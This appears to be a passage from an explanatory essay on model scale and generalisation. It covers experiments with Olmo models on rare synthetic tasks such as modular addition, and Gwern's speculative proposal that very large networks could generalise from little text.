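To find the cause, they studied a simplified network and proved that its most economical solution is to keep the most useful features, counting both how often a feature is needed and how much it helps. A small network fills up with features for common tasks. It learns a little from each example of a rare task, but training on the common tasks overwrites this before the next example arrives. A larger network can handle the common tasks well enough that they stop driving changes to its weights, so it keeps what it has learned about the rare task and builds on it.

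To test this on language models, the researchers trained Olmo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. One was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Task examples appeared at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned much rarer versions of the tasks and could answer cases they hadn't seen. For addition, only larger models that saw frequent examples jumped from memorising to generalising late in training.

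Timing also mattered. A model learned less when the researchers gave it the same total number of examples in widely separated bursts than when the examples came steadily. In a 20-million-parameter model, training on ordinary text often happened to shift the weights involved in the comparison task in directions that affected the task. The billion-parameter model had almost no such interference.

Nanda's network, trained only on modular addition, learned it with about 200,000 parameters, so any of these models is large enough to store the method. The smaller ones lacked a way to learn it while also learning everything else in the text. A network might therefore need to be large to find a compact procedure, even if a much smaller one could run it. This makes the failure of small models to learn reasoning from web text only weak evidence that a procedure for reasoning must be large.

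Huang and colleagues also think that raising a task's frequency in the data may sometimes be more efficient than using a larger model, which fits the success of HRM-Text's exercises. But their results on memory go against Karpathy's view. A network that retains rare examples for longer has a better chance of learning what they have in common, so some memorisation may help it learn general rules. They didn't test the largest language models, or small ones that train for an unusually long time, and their two artificial tasks may not represent reasoning very well.

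### Gwern's case for much larger networks

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern notes that people read far less than language models and remember little of what they read, yet generalise more reliably. He also notes that the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. He suggests that these facts are related, and that a network with over 10 trillion parameters, possibly over 100 trillion, might learn to generalise like a person from only about 100 million words of very varied text.

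His explanation builds on grokking. He thinks ordinary training settles on the nearest good solution, which is a mixture of memorised answers and shortcuts. A very large network would have more routes from that solution to a simpler, more general one. Training would alternate between large and small changes to the weights, with the large ones moving the network away from its memorised solutions. Such a network would do badly on tests of knowledge and might look like a failure until quite late in training.

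Gwern calls this proposal speculative and reports no experiments. He suggests trying it first on arithmetic and small pictures, where researchers could check whether the network had found a real algorithm.

There is good reason to doubt Gwern's proposal, because the network could memorise its training data instead of learning general methods. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 100 trillion parameters could store 360 trillion bits. If each character of text takes 0.7 bits, 100 million words come to roughly 400 million bits, so the network could store its whole corpus nearly a million times over. Gwern argued earlier that networks learned general methods because they ran out of room to memorise. This network would have room to spare, so the proposal depends on the training schedule to prevent memorisation. In the small experiments on in-context learning, wider networks memorised more,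 although they weren't trained the way Gwern proposes.

Even if he is right, the finished model might not have to be large. Gwern expects that once the network has found the general algorithm, engineers could prune the network to a much smaller model and then teach that model whatever facts it needs.
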